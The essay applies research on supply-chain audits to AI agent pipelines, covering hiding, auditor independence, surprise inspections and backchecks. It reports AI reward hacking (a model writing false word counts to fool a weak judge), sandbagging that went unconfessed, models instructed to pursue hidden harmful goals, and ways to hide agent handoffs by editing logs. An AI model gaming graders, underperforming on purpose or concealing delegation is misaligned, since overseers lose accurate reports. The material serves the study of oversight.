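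The paper presents its results as support for the Accord, set up by European retailers, and the Alliance, set up by North American ones. Both were created after Rana Plaza so that retailers could jointly inspect factories in Bangladesh and penalise unsafe ones. However, the paper's model leaves out hiding. In Plambeck and Taylor's model, a collective penalty raises the amount at stake. Doubling the margin in the worked example from 10 to 20, at an audit effort of 0.5, raises hiding from 0.349 to 0.714 and reduces care from 0.163 to 0.143. To avoid this, joint audits would also have to make hiding harder. They might, since a supplier can't show each buyer different papers when the buyers send one inspector.

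### What happened when Gap began to threaten its suppliers

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards*, Amengual and Distelhorst (2020) tested the effect of penalties using ten years of records from the clothing retailer Gap, including repeated audits of 1,366 factories in 33 countries. Auditors visit each factory about once a year and check for more than 700 categories of violation. A system calculates a score from their findings, and factories that score below a fixed threshold fail.

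Until 2016, failing an audit had few commercial consequences for Gap's suppliers. Gap's staff told the factory that its standards were too low and helped it improve, and Gap dropped failing factories about as rarely as passing ones. From mid-2016, Gap's purchasing managers also warned failing factories that they might lose its business if they failed again, and Gap dropped more of the factories that failed twice.

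Amengual and Distelhorst used a regression discontinuity design, which compares factories that scored just below the passing threshold with those just above it. Comparing all failing factories with all passing ones would be misleading because they differ in many ways, but the two groups near the threshold are nearly alike except that one failed. The difference in their scores at the next audit therefore estimates the effect of failing.

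Without the threat, failing an audit made no detectable difference to a factory's next score. The estimate for 2010–2014 was −1.2 points (95% confidence interval −4.0 to 1.6), and the estimates for 2015 to mid-2016 were also near zero but much less precise. With the threat, failing raised the next score by 11.6 points (interval 2.8 to 20.4), or 0.8 standard deviations, and made a factory 22 percentage points more likely to pass. Across all factories that failed after the change, the average number of the most serious violations fell from 0.8 to 0.2 by the next audit.

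This goes against a common view among researchers and companies that cooperation works better than threats, but it is consistent with the hiding model. The model predicts that an audit with nothing at stake will affect neither care nor hiding, which fits the years before 2016. Once something is at stake, it predicts that threats will improve care unless hiding already works well. Gap's auditors cross-check documents, interview workers and choose payslips that managers can't predict, so hiding may have been too difficult for threats to backfire. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the study did not measure hiding.

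A higher score could also come from better hiding, just as the pass rate in the worked example rises while care falls. The best evidence against this comes from factories inspected by Better Work, a programme of the International Labour Organization and the International Finance Corporation. Two officials arrive unannounced, and they generally don't know the details of the buyers' rating systems. In these audits, failing under the threat raised the next score by 29 points, but the estimate rests on 38 audits, with an interval from 5.5 to 53.1. Gap also used Better Work's audits in place of its own at these factories, so the factories had as much reason to hide problems from Better Work as from Gap. The Better Work results make biased scoring by Gap's staff an unlikely explanation, but surprise visits only make hiding harder and don't rule it out.

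The effect was concentrated in factories that had supplied Gap for at least six years, where the estimate was 26 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 4 points for newer suppliers. Gap often buys more than a third of a factory's output, so a small customer that made the same threat might get no response. A study that Amengual and Distelhorst cite found that buyers and garment suppliers in Bangladesh worked together for only two years on average.

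The results also provide little evidence about subcontracting. Gap classes unauthorized subcontracting among the most serious violations, but it came up in only about 2% of audits. The estimated effects are on the overall score, which a factory can raise by clearing its fire exits while still subcontracting orders without authorization.

There is also evidence that people under audit shift to activities that auditors check less. In *Distortion by Audit*, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz used a regression discontinuity to study public purchasing in Chile. Auditors there made more than twice as many checks on competitive auctions as on comparable contracts awarded directly, and found twice as many infractions. Audits led public bodies to use fewer auctions because auctions had more rules to break, though the bodies were not necessarily hiding anything.

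### Disclosure without punishment

Some regulators and buyers are more lenient about problems that a company reports than about problems they discover themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, has a policy of reducing penalties for companies that report their own violations. According to Wang and colleagues, Levi's ends its contract with a supplier that tries to hide a failure but works on a solution with one that discloses it.

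These examples of the policy do not show that it works. Counting reports would not show this either, because the companies that come forward may be those with the least to hide. To find out, a regulator would have to offer leniency to some companies and not others, then inspect both groups. The apparel suppliers that Caro and colleagues studied told inspectors where their orders had gone while nobody punished them for it, but the study had no comparison group facing penalties.

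Researchers can run that kind of experiment on AI models because they control what a model gets rewarded for. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a "confession". The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything uncertain. A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that admits to cheating therefore keeps whatever reward it gained by cheating and gets more for the admission.

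OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of all cases. The total includes cases in which it behaved well, so if it broke instructions half the time, it would have concealed or overlooked roughly 9% of its breaches.

One of the experiments closely resembles the hiding model. OpenAI trained a model to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, with a weak model as the judge. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to appear compliant by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more honest over time, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

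*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares confessions to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in. It also explains why the model didn't learn to fool the judge that scores its confessions. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, it will learn to trick the grader. A false confession might also get past the judge half the time, but an honest one is easy to write and easy to check, because the model only has to point to what it did. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, honesty gets more reward. This argument is weaker for breaches that leave nothing to point to or that the model doesn't recognise, and OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from real confusion.

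The method has gaps. After training, the model did worse on a test for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. It usually admitted giving wrong answers, but not that it gave them to stay below a score that would have prevented its release. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may answer questions honestly without volunteering what nobody thought to ask about. And a confession comes too late to prevent the breach.

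In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) got a similar effect from much simpler training. They trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. Next, they told the models to pursue a hidden harmful goal alongside a user's task without getting caught, and questioned them afterwards. Questioning the trained models identified the hidden goals almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that are correct. The untrained model lied and scored 0. The trained models revealed the details less reliably, giving between 28% and 100% of them.

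An auditor can also try to make a model describe habits it learned in training. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) add a small set of extra weights to a model so that it describes its own hidden behaviour. The method detected all seven behaviours they had implanted, but it requires access to the model and to the data used to fine-tune it, which a vendor's customer rarely has.

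None of these experiments involved a concealed handoff, but they suggest that an agent could learn to answer truthfully when asked which other agents and companies it used. In the insurer's case, vendor A's agent doesn't know about model C, and B's agent may never have received the list of approved companies, so both could answer honestly without revealing a breach. An auditor therefore has to ask every agent in the chain to name the agents and companies it used, instead of asking whether anyone broke a rule.

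### Care and hiding in a company that runs agents

For the insurer, *a* is the chance that a check would expose the transfer to C if B did not hide it. This chance depends on how many of the 1,000 claims the insurer traces and how well it traces them. B's care, *r*, is its effort to keep the work with approved companies, such as reserving enough capacity for busy days and passing the insurer's conditions to its agents. Hiding, *h*, could mean relabelling C's translations as B's own, deleting C from the logs or instructing an agent not to name subcontractors in its reports.

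No one seems to have measured these costs for agent vendors, but some probably differ a great deal from a factory's. Auditing is cheaper because software can read every log entry, whereas an inspector visits a factory for a day or two a year. Hiding is probably cheaper too, because B only needs a script that replaces one name with another, and the script costs about the same for 80 claims as for 80,000. A factory that sends shirts to a workshop has to move cloth, prepare papers and rely on many people's silence.

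In the model, if auditing and hiding both become easier, customers are more inclined to choose a full audit (*a* = 1), but easier hiding makes a full audit backfire. Reading more of the logs that B supplies would then mostly lead B to edit them better. Customers would do better to make hiding harder, for example by checking B's account against records that B cannot alter.

The model applies to B as a company, which gains and loses money, but B's agent has no profit to protect. Whether the agent follows the insurer's list or disguises a breach depends on its training and the instructions in its context window. Threatening to cancel the contract may change how B configures the agent, but it has no direct effect on an agent whose training is finished. The nearest equivalent to the supplier's margin is the reward during training. If graders penalise only the unauthorized handoffs they notice,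 training can produce an agent that makes fewer of them or one that makes them harder to notice, like the model that wrote false word counts.

An amnesty has to cover both the agent and the company. OpenAI can promise that a confession won't reduce a model's reward, but company B decides whether to ask its agents for confessions and whether to pass them on. If the insurer fines B for every transfer an agent admits, B's cheapest response is to stop asking for confessions.

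The insurer could use terms like Levi's, ending the contract if B conceals a transfer and helping to fix the problem if B reports one promptly. Suppose it would cost $2,000 to have an approved company redo the 80 translations and to get C's operator to delete its copies, and that B could reliably conceal the transfer for $50. On Wang and colleagues' reasoning, the insurer can ask B to pay no more than $50 of the bill. Paying the other $1,950 may seem unfair to an insurer whose contract B has just broken, and it could encourage B to be careless next time. The insurer can recover more from B only if it first makes the transfer harder to conceal.

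## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

Plambeck and Taylor's model of hiding assumes that an auditor who finds a problem will report it, but real audits are less reliable. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows (Short, Toffel and Hugill, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, 2016).

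One reason auditors miss things is that the audited company usually chooses and pays them. An auditor who writes a strict report may lose next year's job, and a company with something to hide can look for a lenient auditor.

### An experiment with polluting plants

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when companies can no longer choose their auditor. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. In the plants they studied, a private audit firm visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and smoke, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules look strict on paper, since no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator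 can strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports.

The prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants reported paying about $480 for an audit, and some people in the industry said a report could cost as little as $200. Doing the job properly at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about $800.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the usual one. The reform ran for two years and had four parts:

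- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These second measurements, called backchecks, covered the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
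- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Late in the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at some of the plants under the usual system, where auditors did not expect them. Auditors had reported about 84.5% of readings at these plants as within the legal limit, compared with 55.7% in the backchecks. The gap of 29 percentage points is a net estimate of how often auditors falsely reported compliance.

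The false readings also tended to fall just under the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. Such a reading passes and probably attracts less attention than a very clean one.

Under the reformed system, the gap shrank by 23 points, or about 80%. The improvement was smaller for water pollution, at about 60%, and auditors still reported suspiciously many readings for airborne particles just under the limit.

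About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system, with nearly all of the improvement in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many remained over the limit. Those plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

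The size of this effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are real, because those plants had poor records and their other samples were also dirty.

These results fit the hiding model. Buying a clean report is a cheap way for a plant to hide its pollution, and the reform made that harder. Inspecting more often seems to have done less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), an evaluation report on the same project, describes a parallel trial that raised government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but the estimated fall in pollution was only about 0.1 standard deviations and not statistically distinguishable from zero.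 That analysis was preliminary, and the true effects of the two reforms could be closer than the estimates suggest.

### Why it is unclear which part worked

Attracting more honest auditors can't explain the reform's effect. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (9 of the 42 firms in the first year and 15 of the 34 in the second), so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the reformed system, and the difference was 15 points without this adjustment. Extra income that let firms do better work can't explain the result either, since they could have spent it on audits under either system.

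This comparison uses only the auditors' own readings. A stricter version subtracts the backcheck reading from each auditor's reading, to allow for real differences in pollution. It gives similar results but relies on far fewer readings, so chance could explain the result for individual firms (p = 0.12).

The experiment can't show which of the four parts made auditors more honest, because every plant in the reformed group got all four. No plant had backchecks without random assignment, for example. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected the parts to depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with backchecks. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, a randomly assigned auditor may still make up readings. And without backchecks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or share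 it with the plant.

Accuracy pay started a year later than the other reforms, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Pollution readings at plants in the reformed group had been falling from season to season, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay began. The comparison group had no such jump. But the researchers did not randomise the timing. They also reassigned auditors at the start of that year and used the first year's readings to show auditors how the scoring worked, and either change could have contributed to the jump.

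Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the whole package costs $1,300 per plant and yields $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They warn that the results might weaken over time if the backcheckers began to collude with the auditors.

### What nearly 17,000 factory audits add

The Gujarat experiment covered two regions and mostly textile plants. Short and colleagues studied a much wider range of ordinary audits. One large auditing company carried out all 16,795 of them, at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit, in categories such as child labour, working hours, pay and fire safety. The table shows how this number varied with who paid and who was on the audit team.

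| Difference between audits | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer (0.6 per audit) |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer (0.3) |
| The best-trained member had taken one more training course | 2% more (0.14) |
| The team was all female, instead of all male | about 5% more (0.35) |
| The team was mixed, instead of all male | 7% more (nearly 0.5) |

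Experience also mattered, though each extra year added less than the one before. A graduate degree made no detectable difference. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors tend to look where they looked last time and may grow close to the managers. Auditors told the researchers that factory workers are mostly women and talk more openly to other women, which may explain the difference between male and female teams.

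Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for the year and for how many times the company had audited it, so the 8% gap can't arise simply because suppliers pay for audits at better factories. But the study is correlational, and a factory may change between audits. If suppliers tended to pay just after they had fixed their problems, those audits would show fewer violations even if every auditor were honest. Interviews at the auditing company indicate that buyers usually decided who paid and apparently did not base the decision on the factory's record, which makes this explanation less likely. Short and colleagues still say they can't rule it out, and they call for randomised experiments.

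The study also had no backchecks, so a longer list of violations may come from a more thorough auditor or from a fussier one. One violation category covers the treatment of subcontractors, but none covers subcontracting without permission.

The 8% isn't directly comparable with the 80% in Gujarat. The 80% is the fall in false reports after four changes at once, while the 8% is a difference in all violations reported, depending on who paid. Suppliers in the factory study also seem to have had little say over who audited them, even when they paid. Paying the auditor may distort a report much less than being able to replace the auditor does, but neither study tests this directly.

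### The auditors that AI companies will hire

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They follow an accord signed at the White House in September, under which companies set up their own safety controls and submit them to internal and independent external reviews (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Self-policing, internal checks*).

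Each company hires its own auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the reform. In listing the deadlines, Stan does not mention agents passing work to other agents or companies. Because the companies design the controls, an auditor may have reason to examine these handoffs only where a company has chosen to control them.

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to commission an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, explains that the developer must "retain" the auditor, which means the developer chooses and pays. But according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, and payment can't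 depend on the results.

These limits would prevent a developer from paying only for a clean report. The auditor would still have an interest in being rehired, which was also part of the problem in Gujarat. Other parts of the law may help. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. It must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days and send it to the state's attorney general, and it can't punish employees who report violations. Failing to have the audit done can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

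Illinois could borrow more from Gujarat. Its law already lets a state agency charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, so legislators could extend this to a central pool for audit fees. Random assignment would be harder, because there are few large developers and probably few auditors qualified to examine them. An auditor may also need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning a client's business is costly. They also note that auditors in a concentrated market have more of a reputation to protect, but that recent US history suggests concern for reputation is not enough without oversight.

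Most agent pipelines will fall outside the Illinois audits. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The audit covers compliance with the section on the developer's safety framework, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). That framework deals with catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. In the insurer's case, the law probably doesn't cover vendors A and B, and sending 80 claims to an unlisted model falls far short of a catastrophic risk.

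The law is more likely to cover a developer's own teams of agents. According to LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315*, the framework must address risks from a developer's internal use of its models. The law's list of catastrophic risks also includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. An auditor might therefore ask whether a developer can trace what its agents delegate, but only as part of checking how the developer manages those risks.

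### A backcheck for the insurer

The insurer will have to arrange its own audit. Its contract with A can give the insurer the right to choose and pay the auditor, and require A to secure the same right for the insurer at B. This removes the vendors' influence over the auditor, but the insurer may prefer not to hear about a breach that it would then have to report to a regulator. An auditor who senses this may not look very hard, so the auditor's work is worth checking even when the vendors don't pay for it.

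No one seems to have tested backchecks on agent pipelines, so this example is an inference from Gujarat with invented numbers. Suppose the auditor reruns a random 200 of the 1,000 claims, using the models and instructions that A and B say they used. The auditor then reports that 2% of A's original summaries for these claims disagree with the new ones on an important fact, such as a diagnosis or a date.

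A second firm, which does no other work for the vendors or the auditor, then picks 40 of those 200 claims at random and repeats the exercise. It should run the models itself rather than send the claims through B's service, because B could use an approved model for the test and C for everyday work. It should also use the same versions of the models and run them soon, before their developers withdraw or update them.

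The two firms will not get identical results, because a model's output varies from run to run. The same problem arose in Gujarat, where a plant's emissions vary from day to day. Duflo and colleagues therefore scored auditors on the average gap across several pollutants and did not expect each reading to match. The insurer can similarly count disagreements across a sample of claims. If the true rate of disagreement is 2%, the second firm has less than a 1% chance of finding four or more disagreements in 40 claims. If the true rate is 12%, it has a 72% chance. Finding four or more would therefore be good reason to question the auditor's report, though it would not show whether the auditor invented the figure, made a mistake or used different settings.

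Rerunning claims is much worse at revealing who did the work. Suppose the approved model's new translation differs noticeably from the original 60% of the time when the approved model also produced the original, and 90% of the time when C did. Since C handled 8% of the claims, a noticeable difference raises the probability that C handled a particular claim from 8% to only about 12%. A close match is also weak evidence, since two good models may translate a simple sentence the same way. Telling models apart takes statistical tests on many outputs.

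Variation also makes rare mistakes hard to reproduce. If B's agent drops a "not" from a medical report once in 50 runs, a new run will be correct 98% of the time. The new run may expose the mistake in the original, but it can't show whether a different model, an altered instruction or chance caused it. To check an auditor's statement that only approved companies handled the claims, the second firm has to retrace the same claims through records from A and B.

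The insurer could avoid the problem of variation by planting handoffs itself. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which the principal secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports the change. The insurer could set up an unlisted model of its own and have A send it ten invented claims. An auditor who traces a random 20% of all claims would have an 89% chance of tracing at least one of the ten, and should then report it. The test works only if A keeps it secret from the auditor. It shows whether the auditor reports handoffs that appear in the records, but not whether the auditor would notice one that B had removed.

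## Surprise visits, prepared records and audits that stop at the first tier

A factory that knows when an auditor is coming can arrange much of what the auditor sees, so even an honest auditor whom the factory neither chose nor paid can write an inaccurate report.

An audit of working conditions may take only a day or two on site, according to *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (Canning, 2025), a report for a US labour rights group. The auditor typically meets the managers, tours the building, reads a sample of payslips and time sheets, interviews some workers and lists the problems to fix. LeBaron, Lister and Dauvergne (2017), in *Governing Global Supply Chain Sustainability through the Ethical Audit Regime*, point out that private auditors can't make an owner unlock a door or a drawer, and can't protect a worker who speaks out. They usually see only the areas the factory shows them and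 the workers who are there that day.

### What a factory can prepare

Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) describes how factories deceive auditors. Transparentem, a non-profit that investigates supply chains, interviewed garment workers in India, Malaysia and Myanmar away from their workplaces and without their employers' knowledge. The table combines the workers' accounts with earlier research that the report cites.

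| Part of the audit | How factories have prepared for it |
|---|---|
| Tour of the building | Hiding under-age workers or telling them to stay away, walling off rooms, taking the auditor to a better "show factory" |
| Records | Keeping a second set of payslips and time sheets, logging training that never happened, inventing whole teams of workers |
| Interviews | Telling workers what to say, steering the auditor away from those with complaints |

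Some of these preparations, such as sending the youngest workers home for the day, require the factory to know the audit date. Others are permanent. A factory that keeps two sets of books has the false set ready all year, and in some of Transparentem's cases recruiters had falsified a worker's date of birth before the job began. A surprise visit is a good way to catch the first kind of deception but does much less against the second.

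Factories can also hire consultants to help them pass audits. According to Riles (2021), in the review *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?*, Sarosh Kuruvilla of Cornell University describes a Chinese consulting industry in his 2021 book on private labour regulation. Its coaches get factories through audits even when working conditions break the buyer's code. Reporters for the South China Morning Post's *Bribes, fake factories and forged documents* posed as a factory owner and found a consultant in Shanghai who guaranteed a pass as long as the owner kept "troublemakers" away on the day and made sure workers gave the recommended answers.

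Some consultants are former auditors. An interviewee told LeBaron and colleagues about a factory where one buyer's auditor wanted the fire extinguisher 36 inches from the floor and another buyer's auditor wanted it at 32. The factory was advised to install two hooks and move the extinguisher before each visit. This is harmless, and arguably the buyers' own fault, but a factory can also change its time sheets to suit each auditor.

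### How often the records are false

The largest count comes from Kuruvilla's research group, which spent two years persuading clothing companies, suppliers and others to share their audit data. The data covered 40,458 factory audits in 13 countries over seven years, according to The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*. About 45% of the audits relied on falsified or unreliable information. In China and India, where 31,652 of the audits took place, the share was more than half.

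The rate of unreliable audits was lower in the other 11 countries. If at least half of the Chinese and Indian audits were unreliable, then given the totals, at most about 30% of the remaining 8,806 were. The overall figure of 45% therefore mostly reflects China and India, and a buyer shouldn't assume that it applies to suppliers elsewhere.

The false records made factories look better. Unreliable audits showed shorter working hours and much higher compliance with wage laws than reliable ones did. A buyer who averages audit scores will therefore overestimate working conditions, and may reward factories that falsify their records.

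The count could be too low or too high. An audit counts as unreliable only if someone notices a problem, so the best forgeries were probably counted as reliable. But "unreliable" is broader than "falsified", and some of these factories may have kept poor records without intending to deceive. The group signed non-disclosure agreements to get the data, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how it classified the audits.

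Smaller counts suggest the problem is at least common. The Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories for brands, found fake wage records at 40% of the suppliers it audited in 2010. In a 2018 survey of 203 auditors from 16 countries, 40% said they had met workers who seemed to have been coached. Transparentem, which cites both figures, found evidence of deception at most of the nearly 20 factories and mills it investigated. Its investigators didn't ask every worker about audits, though, and it doesn't present these workplaces as typical of their countries.

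### The implant maker that passed its audits

Scheduled audits can miss problems even in high-risk products such as medical devices. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants that hundreds of thousands of women received. It filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010.

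EU law required PIP to hire a "notified body", a private company that assesses a manufacturer's designs and quality system. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. The Court of Justice of the European Union described TÜV Rheinland's work in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a case brought by a German patient. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant inspected. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted to police that he had ordered staff to hide the unapproved silicone from the auditors.

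The patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to read business records, test devices or arrive unannounced, although they had to act on any evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. TÜV Rheinland had checked PIP's system for making implants, which was sound on paper.

The European Commission then recommended, in September 2013, that notified bodies carry out unannounced audits at least once every three years, each lasting at least a day and with at least two auditors. The auditors could also visit a critical subcontractor or crucial supplier if that was likely to be more effective. The recommendation was not binding, but the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, made unannounced audits compulsory. Annex IX requires at least one every five years, at the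 manufacturer's site and, "where appropriate", at its suppliers or subcontractors. The notified body must keep its plan for these visits secret from the manufacturer and test a sample of devices or of material from the production line.

The new rules combine surprise visits with a wider search, and PIP's case can't show which matters more. An auditor who compared silicone purchases with implant sales might well have caught PIP even after giving a month's notice, while one who read only the quality manual would probably have missed the fraud again, even on an unannounced visit.

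### Comparing announced and unannounced inspections

Surprise inspections often find more problems than announced ones, but inspectors also tend to use them where they already suspect something. A fair comparison therefore requires choosing at random which sites get advance warning.

Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, ran such a test in 23 Danish public hospitals. They told every hospital when inspectors would meet with it to present their findings, and let it assume the inspection would take place on the two days before. This was true for 11 hospitals. At the other 12, the inspectors arrived about three months early. Each inspection covered up to 113 indicators in several departments, and together the inspections produced 16,202 measurements.

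Surprise visits made almost no difference to compliance. Hospitals met about 96% of the standards in both groups. Compliance was 0.6 percentage points lower in the hospitals that had surprise visits, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 5 points.

This is good evidence about hospitals with no reason to prepare. Ehlers and colleagues had agreed that the results would stay private and have no effect on accreditation, so a hospital that knew the date gained nothing by preparing for it. The hiding model predicts the same result when an audit has no consequences. A supplier that could lose its largest customer does have a reason to prepare, so a null result from Denmark is weak evidence of what that supplier would do with eight weeks' notice.

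Inspectors who arrive unannounced also may not see an ordinary day. According to The Rheumatologist, a study by Barnett, Olenski and Jena found that patient deaths at US hospitals fell modestly during unannounced inspections. Staff may be more careful when someone is watching, which would make a hospital look slightly better than it usually is.

### Foreign drug plants

The stakes are much higher when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects drug plants. Plants that sell to the United States must meet the same standards wherever they are, but the FDA has usually inspected American plants without warning and given foreign ones notice. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *In the Spotlight* reports that foreign plants may get up to 12 weeks' notice.

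The FDA tried shorter notice and surprise visits in India in 2014 and 2015. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Press FDA Over Inadequate Inspection of Drug Manufacturing*, the programme exposed widespread misconduct, including falsified quality records, and the FDA then dropped it. The committee presents the programme as a success, but also notes that the FDA had chosen plants it already believed had significant problems. Inspectors would have expected to find more at those plants even with notice. The pilot therefore shows that surprise visits can uncover fraud, but not how many cases a scheduled visit would have missed.

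Inspection data from the pandemic show how strong this selection effect can be. The FDA gives its most serious classification to inspections that find problems warranting regulatory action. According to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the share of inspections with that classification rose from 13% in fiscal 2019 to 30% in fiscal 2021. The number of inspections fell from 1,671 to 365 over that period, so the number of serious cases roughly halved. The FDA had cut routine visits and kept more of those it made in response to a specific concern. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Send Follow Up Letter to FDA* describes a later letter, which cites a study that found a sharp rise in citations at foreign plants in 2022. Every plant had advance notice that year, so surprise can't explain the increase.

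A second pilot, which the FDA began in March 2022, could provide a better comparison. It includes both announced and unannounced inspections in India and China. The FDA counts an inspection as unannounced if the plant gets 72 hours' notice or less, and some plants get less than an hour. Plants in the comparison group get at least eight weeks. The FDA plans about 250 inspections of each kind.

By May 2024, the FDA had started 110 unannounced inspections and 32 with notice. The unannounced visits also ran into practical problems. At one address the company had gone out of business, at another the staff weren't ready for an inspection, and twice the FDA's investigators found a foreign regulator already on site. The FDA also decided to send two investigators on each unannounced visit for safety, although most of its inspections had previously used one. If only unannounced inspections get a second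 investigator, that may account for part of any difference in results between them and announced inspections.

Even the full pilot will miss small effects. Suppose 13% of announced inspections end in the most serious classification. With 250 inspections in each group, the FDA would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the rate for unannounced inspections were about 23% or higher. The two groups must also contain similar plants, which random assignment would ensure. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged* reports that the agency was still evaluating interim results in January 2025. According to GAO, FDA officials expected the pilot's phases to take several years, and the final evaluation has to wait until all of them are complete.

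On 6 May 2025, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad (Eglovitch and Mezher, 2025, *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order*). The agency argued that advance notice undermines inspections, and said it finds serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign firms get advance warning. This comparison can't isolate the effect of notice, because foreign and domestic plants differ in many other ways. An FDA official later said that the number of unannounced drug inspections in India and China rose again in fiscal 2026 (RAPS, *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*).

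The case for surprise visits therefore rests mainly on well-documented evidence of how factories prepare, and much less on measured differences in what inspectors find. It is still a reasonable case, because an unannounced visit costs somewhat more but gives a dishonest plant less time to prepare, and no study here suggests that it finds less.

### Where audits stop

Surprise visits don't help at factories that nobody inspects. LeBaron and colleagues surveyed 31 suppliers at a large trade fair in China in 2012 and later held 38 interviews with auditors and the companies that hire them. The buyer decides how far down the supply chain an audit goes. Many retailers audit only their direct suppliers, or a fraction of them, and expect those suppliers to audit the next tier. Many of the suppliers at the fair did not audit their subcontractors and knew little about working conditions there.

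Auditing only the first tier may push work into the second. Some auditors told LeBaron and colleagues that direct suppliers facing more audits had turned to unauthorized subcontracting, which moves the violations to sites the auditor won't visit. These interviews can't show how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately picked suppliers with brand customers and audited certificates. But Plambeck and Taylor's model predicts the same for suppliers that are already good at disguising transfers.

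The Bangladesh Accord, signed in 2013 after the Rana Plaza collapse, differed from an ordinary audit programme in several ways. It was a legally binding contract between more than 200 brands and two international union federations, and the unions could take a brand to arbitration. In 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle such a case. Independent engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories for fire, electrical and structural hazards, and the Accord published their findings for each factory. Workers could report dangers through a complaints system and had the right to refuse unsafe work. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any that wouldn't make them.

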